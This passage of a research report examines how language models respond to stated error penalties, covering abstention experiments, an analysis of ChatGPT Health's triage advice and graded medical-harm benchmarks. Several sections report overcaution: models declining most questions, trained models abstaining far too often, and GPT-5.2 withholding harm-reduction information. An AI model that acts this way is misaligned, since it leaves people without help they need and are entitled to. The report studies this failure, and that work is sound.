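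With an open rubric, evaluators can also set the penalty to zero and tell the model to guess, which removes the disadvantage careful models have on accuracy. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it declined most questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5 percent. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2 percent. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses seem to have been right, so most of its original abstentions were sensible.

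Someone still has to choose a penalty of 9 for the elevator question and 1 for the acronym. An open rubric also can't test whether a model recognises a dangerous question without help. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. They suggest that tests with unstated penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model recognises the danger itself, although assessing the harms would be difficult.

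### The case study

Kalai and colleagues then examined whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a consistency check, a method that reduces hallucinations. The model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they conflict. When the rubric prohibited abstaining, the model chose the better answer instead. In February 2026 they tested the method on four leading models, using all the SimpleQA questions.

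| Model | Accuracy with no rule stated, without → with the check | Score at a stated penalty of 0 | Score at a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when the prompt stated no scoring rule, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With an open rubric, the check raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

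The models responded to the stated penalties. Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. All the models abstained more at higher thresholds.

The models didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90 percent of a model's answers were right. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, but a model that accurately doubted its answers and gave them anyway could get the same score.

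### Models that answer regardless

Before their training experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers. The prompt offered "I don't know" for 0 points and told the model to maximise its expected reward. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, at any penalty. Their error rates ranged from 6 to 36 percent. At a penalty of 25, even a model that is wrong 6 percent of the time loses an average of 0.56 points per question.

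The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of primary-school mathematics problems. That is reasonable at low penalties, because a model that is 95 percent sure should answer at any penalty below 19. It is harder to defend at a penalty of 100, where answering requires 99 percent confidence.

Some models abstained more often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when told of a higher penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9 percent with no penalty to 20.8 percent at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6 to 10.9 percent. Even the higher rates are far too low, since no model got more than about three-quarters of the questions right.

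A model can identify the risk of answering in its written reasoning and still answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did on one problem. The task was to find the total of two salaries after raises, but the size of one raise was missing. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning mentioned the ambiguity and the 5-point penalty and described "I don't know" as the safest reply, but the model then gave a wrong figure.

RiskEval, the test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also had models state their confidence. It covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, at penalties of up to 100. Abstention stayed low even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the models' answers were wrong. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26 percent of GPT-5-mini's decisions on that exam matched what its stated confidence implied. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best match, at 62 percent, probably because it was extremely overconfident,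 so its stated confidence often justified answering. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. When scores are divided by 1 + *L* to make different penalties comparable, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to just below zero, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from −0.78 to −0.46. No model reached zero, the score for declining every question. The models' stated confidence contained useful information that they had not acted on, but it was too high for the threshold to work properly.

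### Moon's test of threshold-following

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated whether a model treats abstaining as an option from whether it applies the stated threshold. Most tests combine the two. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three training stages of four small open models. Moon gave them trivia questions with the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues. In half of the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

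| Average abstention rate (%) | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of 75 percent, the line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention slightly, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Abstention with the line was at 93 percent, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other models. Four of them abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line, and the higher threshold still added at most 3.4 points.

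Other changes in wording also had large effects. At the same 75 percent threshold, stating the rule as a 3-point penalty led to 24 percent abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35 and 10 percent. A sentence that let the model say "I don't know" but gave no threshold led to 55 percent.

Moon's consistency test applies to individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50 percent is at most 50 percent sure of its answer, so it should also decline at 90 percent. The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's confidence, only to assume that it doesn't change with the threshold. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and one broke it on 40 percent. These figures aren't exact failure rates, because the stated threshold might itself alter a model's confidence and some violations may be random. With the line, violations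 were rare, but a model that declines nearly every question has few chances to break the rule.

Moon tested whether the models would follow the threshold if they knew how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon showed them their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model told its answer has a 70 percent chance of being correct should give it at a threshold of 50 percent and withhold it at 90 percent. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the checkpoints averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers.

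Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions themselves, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstentions by only about 3 points. Being able to apply a rule to given numbers was not enough to make them apply it to their own answers.

### Abstaining often is not responding to stakes

A developer who states a penalty of 9 for false statements about load limits and 1 for those about acronyms wants the model to treat the two differently. A model that declines 90 percent of both kinds of question has not adjusted to the penalties, and the user misses many harmless guesses without any benefit. Such a model looks cautious, and at a high penalty it may still outscore a model that answers everything.

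Testing whether a model is sensitive to penalties requires asking it the same questions at different penalties. A sensitive model should abstain more often as the penalty rises, and it should withhold the answers it is least likely to get right. Moon recommends reporting both results along with the abstention rate.

Even counting abstentions is difficult. Without the extra line, Moon's model judge classified about a fifth of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those had no refusal in the first sentence. In three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions were of this kind, so a grader that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence would have missed nearly all of them.

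### Rewarding "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered models points for abstaining. It asked a model 14,267 questions from PopQA, a collection that emphasises obscure facts, and required a confidence estimate with each answer. The text names the model as GPT-5 mini, but the appendix lists the identifier of GPT-5.5. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. With a reward *r* for abstaining, the model should answer only when its confidence is above (1 + *r*)/2.

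| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed (%) | Questions answered (%) | Accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 84.8 | 51.4 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 68.8 | 58.4 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 68.9 | 58.2 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 64.8 | 60.0 |

Offering the model a reward for not answering mattered much more than the size of the reward. Introducing a reward of 0.2 reduced the share of questions it answered by 16 percentage points. Raising the reward to 0.8 reduced the share by just another 4 points, although at that level the model should have answered only when it was 90 percent sure.

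The size of the penalty mattered even less. With the reward for not answering at 0.4 points, the model answered 69 percent of questions whether a wrong answer lost 1 point or 100. At a penalty of 100, it should have answered only when it was more than 99 percent confident, but 42 percent of its answers were wrong. With the reward at 40 points, far more than a right answer could earn, the model should not have answered any questions. The error rates that Zong and colleagues report imply that it still answered about 43 percent of them.

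Adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, had a larger effect than multiplying the penalty by 100. With a reward of 0.4, the principles lowered the share of questions answered from 69 to 56 percent and the error rate among those answers from 42 to 36 percent. Zong and colleagues also asked the model for its best guess after every abstention, to see which answers it was withholding. The principles raised the abstention rate from 48 to 64 percent on questions the model got wrong and from 10 to 19 percent on those it got right.

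Prompts can therefore make a model more selective, which is useful wherever any error is unwelcome, but they are much less useful for setting a particular level of caution. Permission to say "I don't know", with no mention of a penalty, made GPT-5 mini decline 71 percent of the questions and Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model, decline 99.8 percent.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

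If a model doesn't apply a threshold, the developer can do so with ordinary code. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question and then, in a fresh conversation, asked it whether the answer was true. Moon used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. This figure was unreliable, so Moon recalibrated it by using questions with known answers to convert each raw figure into the share of answers with that figure that were right. The program released an answer only if the corrected confidence was above the threshold.

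| Threshold (%) | Answered with the "I abstain" line (%) | Accuracy (%) | Answered with the external threshold (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 82 | 46 | 71 |
| 75 | 9 | 84 | 17 | 82 |
| 90 | 8 | 81 | 4 | 89 |

The number of answers now fell as the threshold rose, which the method guarantees. At 50 percent, the external threshold scored 0.13 points more per question than the line, mainly because it released many more answers. At 75 percent, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. At 90 percent, the external threshold did slightly better than the line, but it released so few answers that it scored barely more than declining every question would.

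The correction has to be fitted to the kind of questions the model will answer. When Moon calibrated confidence on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29 percent of answers at the 75 percent threshold and scored worse than declining everything. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the program too cautious. A developer who calibrated a model on trivia and then set a high threshold for drug doses could likewise find that it answers too often or too rarely. The remedy is to calibrate on dose questions with known answers, and it may not take many. For one model, 100 labelled trivia questions were too few to beat declining everything at 75 percent, but 200 were enough.

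### Training a model to follow the stated threshold

Moon also tried to teach one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to use the threshold itself. Unlike the reinforcement learning experiments, this training showed the model the right decision for each question. It used 2,276 trivia questions with stated thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. The target response was the model's own answer when its recalibrated confidence was above the threshold, and "I don't know" when it wasn't.

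Afterwards it answered 31 percent of new questions at the 50 percent threshold and none at 90 percent. At thresholds of 60 and 75 percent, which had not appeared in training, it answered 4 and 1 percent. But at 30 percent, where it should have answered the most, it answered only 17 percent. The training examples may partly explain this, since only 3.3 percent of those with a 90 percent threshold contained an answer. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question largely removed the learned caution at the 75 percent threshold, raising the share answered from 1 to more than 93 percent.

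A second version, trained on four thresholds, behaved more consistently. It answered 64 percent of questions at a threshold of 30 percent, 27 percent at 50 and 5 percent at 75, and almost never contradicted itself. It also scored better than declining every question would have at the new thresholds of 40 and 60 percent, though not at 75. But it failed a test Moon had set in advance. Its decisions at each new threshold had to match the external threshold at that value better than the one at a neighbouring value used in training. The request for a short reply still removed its caution.

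The failure may be specific to OLMo 3. Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way on two thresholds, scored 0.09 points per question at the new threshold of 75 percent, up from −0.05 before training. Moon trained each of these last two versions only once, so another run could give different results.

### Why the tests disagree

Model size explains only some of the disagreement. Moon's main experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and in three families the larger model made better use of a supplied probability. But Mohamadi and colleagues found little response in much larger systems.

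Newer models may respond better to stated penalties. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' case study came out in the second half of 2025, while many of those that Mohamadi and colleagues tested were older. But Gemini 3 Flash is newer than GPT-5, and RiskEval found that it responded little. Most of the models in these tests came out between 2024 and early 2026, so the results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

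The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues gave models the threshold itself, while Mohamadi and colleagues and RiskEval gave only the points and left the models to work out the threshold. That probably made little difference, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial with penalties, and so did Moon. RiskEval's instruction to "provide your best answer" may have mattered more, because it encourages a model to answer.

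How often GPT-4o abstains depends heavily on the task and the wording. It never abstained on the medical questions of Mohamadi and colleagues, even at a penalty of 100, which was far too bold. But it was far too cautious in an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues that Moon describes, declining 47 percent of questions although it needed only 10 percent confidence to answer. Separating these influences would require giving the same questions to old and new models in several wordings, which none of these studies did.

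Most of the tests also attached arbitrary penalties to trivia or exam questions, where a model has no reason to think a mistake would hurt anyone. A penalty may have more effect when it fits the situation, and some models do follow instructions about how much worse one kind of error is than another when they triage patients.

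## A deployed system: the error costs implied by ChatGPT Health's triage advice

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature that answers health questions. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how urgently it told people to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feature failed to tell the patient to go to an emergency department in 33 of 64 clear emergencies.

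Telling someone with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow is advice rather than a factual claim, but it implies that waiting is safe. The test prompts did not indicate how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip. The advice still reflected some tradeoff between the two errors, which researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University later tried to work out.

### The test and OpenAI's reply

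Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood test results. The team made 16 variants of each version, 960 prompts in total, by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance, or mentioning an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four replies: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already decided which reply was right, or which two were acceptable.

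In all 33 missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of the 128 cases that needed only home care, it recommended more care than necessary, usually a scheduled doctor's visit, but it never sent these patients to an emergency department.

The 64 emergencies were variants of four descriptions, covering two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, so the finding that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies mostly reflects its advice on one kind of asthma attack. In an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it advised going to an emergency department all 128 times.

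OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold as they did in the study. The prompts did tell the model to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

### Inferring a cost ratio from behaviour

ChatGPT Health may have failed to identify the emergencies, or it may have identified the danger but required too much certainty before sending anyone to hospital. Some replies suggest the second explanation. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

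In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations. They give a model a description of a patient and ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs. In a separate query with the same description, they ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. They then calculate which cost ratio best explains the model's decisions across all cases, given its own probabilities.

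Under Elkan's rule for choosing between two actions, the model should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of a needless referral. If *r* is 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

| Cost of a missed emergency relative to a needless referral (*r*) | Refer when the probability is above |
|---|---|
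| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a model estimates five patients' risks of an emergency at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, and refers the last three. Its threshold must be between 10 and 20 percent, so it behaves as if a missed emergency were four to nine times as bad as a needless referral. A real model may refer one patient at 15 percent but not another at 25 percent, so Yamin and colleagues estimate the threshold by fitting a curve that relates the stated probability to the chance of referral. They can estimate only the ratio of the two penalties, because doubling both would leave every decision the same.

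A single threshold described the models well. It generally reproduced between 80 and 100 percent of a model's decisions.

### What the reanalysis found

Yamin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three reasoning levels, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. For their main comparison with ChatGPT Health, they left out the 384 cases in which the physicians would have accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours. That left 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies.

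In these cases, ChatGPT Health caught 48 percent of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10 percent of the other patients to an emergency department. Without instructions about costs, the other models that Yamin and colleagues highlight caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies and gave false alarms in 12 to 28 percent of the other cases.

ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and made about 50 needless referrals. A model that caught 94 percent of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 28 percent, the worst figure in each range, would miss about 4 and make about 143 needless referrals. ChatGPT Health's advice would be better overall only if a missed emergency were less than about three times as bad as a needless referral.

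The models differed much less in their ability to tell which patients were in danger. Yamin and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a random emergency gets a higher probability than a random non-emergency. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, even GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used. When the researchers added textbook cases and counted borderline cases as emergencies, the scores were still between 0.88 and 0.94 at high reasoning levels.

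They conclude that much of the under-triage came from how the product weighed the two errors, and less of it from an inability to recognise emergencies. That is plausible, but the high scores in the main comparison are based on the same four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis.

Each model's default cost ratio is easier to estimate, because the calculation compares the model's decisions with its own probabilities and doesn't depend on the physicians' answers. Yamin and colleagues used all 1,248 cases to estimate these ratios. The defaults were moderately to strongly weighted towards avoiding missed emergencies, depending on the model and its reasoning level.

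### Telling the model what errors cost

Yamin and colleagues then added a cost for each error to the prompt, using the seven ratios in the table above, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as costly as a needless referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50 percent, without increasing needless referrals.

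The models differed in how closely they followed the stated ratio:

| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also followed it closely |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction, but by too little |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Hardly moved |

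The Claude models fell furthest short at the extremes, such as when a missed emergency was 100 times as bad as a needless referral. The models that hardly adjusted kept referring patients at fairly low probabilities, even when the prompt said needless referrals were worse. Giving the models the probability threshold directly, instead of how bad each error was, led to similar results.

A hospital can also apply the threshold outside the model, as Moon did with trivia questions. It would first test thresholds on a modest sample of local cases and choose the one with the lowest total error cost. This can compensate for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, provided the model still ranks patients well and its estimates keep the same relationship to outcomes.

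### What implied costs leave unexplained

ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold could not close that gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied one consistent set of error costs. They could not reproduce the product, because the version originally tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. Their comparison relies on GPT-5-mini as a substitute, although its decisions matched the product's more closely than the other models' did.

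A cost ratio inferred from a model's own probabilities can also make the model look more cautious than it is if the model is poorly calibrated, as most of these were. Suppose a model estimates a 10 percent risk when the true risk is 30 percent, and sends everyone it rates above 10 percent to hospital. Its implied cost ratio is 9, but it sends people only when their true risk is above 30 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3. The implied ratio explains the model's decisions given its stated probabilities, but the true risk is what affects patients.

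The reanalysis also reduces four possible replies to a yes-or-no choice. ChatGPT Health advised too few people to go to hospital, but it also advised too many people with mild complaints to see a doctor. A general preference for saving medical resources would explain only the first error. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead suspect a bias towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because very mild and very serious cases are rare in the training data. A full description of the trade-offs in the product's advice would require a cost for each combination of advice and actual need.

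The measured rate of under-triage also depends on the format of the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the original cases, using only the basic version of each description, without the changes to race, sex and circumstances. With the original prompts, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the emergencies. With the descriptions rewritten in a patient's words, they under-triaged 50 percent when they could answer freely and 21 percent when they had to choose a letter.

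This only partly supports OpenAI's objection. The format greatly changed the result, but more natural questions and answers made it worse. But the scores made the free-text advice look more dangerous than it was. Every reply that counted as a miss recommended being seen the same day, often with instructions to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood glucose reading was high. Model judges had to reduce this advice to one letter, and chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". The physician who checked a sample of replies also disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma patients needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

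An implied cost ratio therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt and answer format. The same model might show a different ratio in ordinary conversation, where it can ask about symptoms before giving advice.

Newer models may also behave differently. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes OpenAI executive Ashley Alexander as saying in July 2026 that the latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99 percent of the time when it is needed and avoid needless escalation 99 percent of the time. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases involving breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst.

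### Small and large triage errors

If every missed emergency carries the same penalty, advice to see a doctor tomorrow is penalized as much as advice to stay home. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, show that accounting for the size of the error can change which model looks safest. They created 4,041 simulated triage conversations from real emergency department records. Eleven models read the completed conversations and assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 for the most urgent to 5 for the least.

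Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, under-triaged the fewest patients, at 34 percent. GPT-5.6 under-triaged 37 percent and Claude Fable 5 under-triaged 41 percent. But the rankings changed when Zhu and colleagues counted only errors of at least two or three levels, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer of these than several open models.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) contains a starker example, comparing two triage systems on 1,185 patients at the most urgent level. Both under-triaged most of them, the first 67 percent and the second 85 percent, but the first was wrong by two or more levels for only 1.9 percent of the patients, compared with 45.1 percent for the second. If the penalty is 1 point for an error of one level and 5 points for a larger one, the first system loses about 75 points per 100 patients and the second about 266.

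Large errors would be easier to catch if models were less confident when they made them. Zhu and colleagues examined cases in which a model placed patients from the two most urgent levels in the two least urgent. Most of the models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in these errors, so a hospital using either model could send cases to a nurse when its confidence was low. With the other models, a confidence threshold would miss many of the worst errors.

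### Why costs affect triage more than abstention

Models responded closely to stated costs in triage but only weakly to stated penalties in most tests of abstention. Newer models may explain some of this difference, but not all of it, because GPT-5-mini followed the stated costs closely in triage when it reasoned, yet usually answered difficult exam questions even when its own confidence and the penalty implied that it should abstain.

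The medical setting is not enough to explain the difference either, because the 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested never abstained on medical exam questions. The instruction to minimise expected cost is also not enough, because those models had a similar instruction to maximise their expected reward.

A more likely explanation is that both choices in triage are useful answers. Sending someone to hospital still helps them, whereas saying "I don't know" goes against training that mostly rewards answering. Medical texts also often advise caution when a missed diagnosis could be fatal, but a model has probably seen little advice about losing 10 points on a trivia question.

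The two tasks also involve different probabilities. In triage, the model estimates the chance that a patient is in danger, which is part of ordinary medical reasoning. To decide whether to abstain, it estimates the chance that its own answer is wrong. Models tend to underestimate that chance, and if a model is nearly always 99 percent confident, raising the threshold for answering from 50 to 90 percent will rarely change whether it answers.

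A direct comparison would use the same patients and error-cost ratios for both tasks. The model would decide whether to send each patient to hospital, and separately whether to name a diagnosis or abstain. If it adjusted its decisions to the error costs only in the first task, its difficulty would be with abstaining or judging its own answers, not with understanding costs.

The triage results are encouraging for severity weights because they suggest that a capable model can take account of how harmful an error would be when it is prompted to and both options are useful. They don't show that the model would become more careful about individual claims in a long reply, such as a dose or a drug interaction.

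### The costs in a model's default advice

A model's decisions imply penalty weights for its errors even if it was given none. Any rule for deciding whom to send to hospital leads to a certain number of needless trips for each emergency it catches, even if nobody chose that number. The model's decisions therefore resemble those of someone who had set a penalty for missing an emergency, though the model need not contain such a figure.

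Because the default varies with the model and the reasoning level, a company that switches to a cheaper model or shortens the model's reasoning may unintentionally change how many emergencies its product misses. Testing the product at one setting would not show whether a poor result came from weak medical judgement or an unsuitable cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing models at several stated ratios, and having a product ask about priorities or use a clearly stated, cautious default.

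They don't propose one correct ratio. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and a parent with a sick child may reasonably want different ones. CRS-Triage, the system trained on emergency visits, used a ratio of 3 as a practical compromise. Counting every error equally is also a choice of ratio, 1, which treats a missed emergency as no worse than an unnecessary trip. A model that followed it would tell a patient with a 40 percent chance of needing emergency care not to go.

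## Graded benchmarks: measuring how harmful errors are

Triage advice can err in only two directions, but most language model replies can go wrong in many more ways. A graded benchmark sorts errors into severity levels and deducts more points for worse ones. In the most thorough medical benchmark of this kind, over 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, which a penalty on false statements would not cover. Severity weights also seem to matter less for ranking systems than for deciding how much work to trust them with.

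### From flat penalties to graded ones

A flat penalty, like the 1 point that AA-Omniscience deducts for any error, is the same whatever the error is about. Suppose two models each get 80 questions right and 20 wrong, for a net score of 60. The first model's errors are all about acronyms, while half of the second's are wrong drug doses. If dosage errors have a severity weight of 9, the first model still scores 60 and the second falls to −20.

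Translators have graded errors by severity for years. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from the 2010s, a reviewer labels each error in a translation minor, major or critical. An awkward phrase is minor, and a mistranslation that changes the meaning is major. An error that could injure someone, such as a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet, is critical. One common set of weights for the three levels is 1, 5 and 25 points, so a leaflet loses more for one wrong dose (25) than for ten awkward phrases (10).

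The weights are conventions, and different versions of MQM have used different ones. When Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google adapted the scheme to machine translation in 2021, they tried a range of weights for major errors and settled on 5, partly because it gave a stable ranking of translation systems.

### NOHARM: harm in real consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 100 written consultations at Stanford's hospitals and clinics, covering ten specialties. In each consultation, a primary care doctor sent a specialist a question about a patient and got advice back. The 2026 version adds ten variants of each case, with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

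To grade advice by harm, the team first listed what a doctor might do in each case. They asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations and merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale. The scale covers whether the action's benefits outweigh its harms and how serious it would be to omit an appropriate action or carry out an inappropriate one. The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5 percent of the actions judged appropriate or inappropriate.

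Mild, moderate and severe harm get weights of 1, 8 and 24. A model judge checks which of the listed actions a reply recommends. Weighted recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the reply includes, counting each by its weight. Weighted precision falls when the reply includes inappropriate actions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

Weighting can reverse which of two replies scores higher. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Leaving out one of them could cause severe harm (weight 24), leaving out either of two others could cause moderate harm (weight 8 each), and leaving out any of the remaining four could cause only mild harm (weight 1 each), for a total weight of 44. A reply that includes everything except the most important action has an unweighted recall of 86 percent and a weighted recall of 45 percent (20/44). A reply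 that includes only the most important action and one of the moderate ones has an unweighted recall of 29 percent and a weighted recall of 73 percent (32/44).

Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights, looking for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. They then chose the lowest weights that met their standard. As in the Google translation work, this makes the ranking less dependent on an arbitrary choice of numbers, but it doesn't show that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

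The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the advice. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. All the models did worse on the variants, even though the correct advice was the same.

For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing. That advice risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any of the real systems. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, would have ranked a model that refused every question above most of the others. Scoring a refusal as 0 treats it as harmless, which is wrong for patients who need treatment.

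The first version of the study found that a model's size, release date and scores on other benchmarks did not reliably predict how safe its advice was. So a developer who improves a model's accuracy on medical exams can't assume that its advice has become safer to the same degree.

These percentages don't estimate how often patients come to harm. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, but few were urgent. A doctor would also normally check the advice before acting on it.

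### Most severe errors are omissions

Across the models, omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. A penalty on false statements doesn't cover omissions, because a reply that fails to mention a necessary test may still contain only true statements.

It may also miss some of the harmful recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious retry "a reasonable approach" and proposed giving other drugs first to reduce the reaction. It also recommended warning her that a second reaction could be worse. The dangerous part of Gemini's reply is a judgement about what to do, so a fact-checker might find nothing to mark as false.

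A penalty that makes a model say less could increase the total harm. Suppose a model makes 100 severe errors, of which 80 are omissions and 20 are harmful recommendations. Halving the harmful recommendations removes 10 errors, but if the penalty also raises omissions by an eighth, it adds 10 errors and cancels the gain. A rise of that size is plausible, since the heaviest weights in the ClaimDiff-RL experiment on image descriptions cut false claims by about two-fifths but nearly doubled the number of missing facts.

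The first version of the NOHARM study examined this trade-off. It measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. The safest models had a moderate level of restraint. Models that recommended very freely were less safe, and so were those that recommended very little, including several from OpenAI. Prompting GPT-5 to be less restrained made its advice safer, but the same change made the advice of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less restrained, more dangerous.

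*IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions separately, from 0 to 4, by how much harm they could do. It shows that the same model can omit little of importance on one subject but leave out dangerous amounts on another. In ten "Golden Hour" scenarios (emergencies in which the first hour is critical), GPT-5.2's omission score averaged 0.7. In nine scenarios about harm reduction (making risky activities such as drug use less dangerous), it averaged 1.8, and one reply got the maximum of 4. Claude Opus averaged 0.5 and 0.7 on the same two sets. Many of these scores come from a single reply, so the averages are rough, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 withheld information on the subjects where a cautious developer might most want it to.

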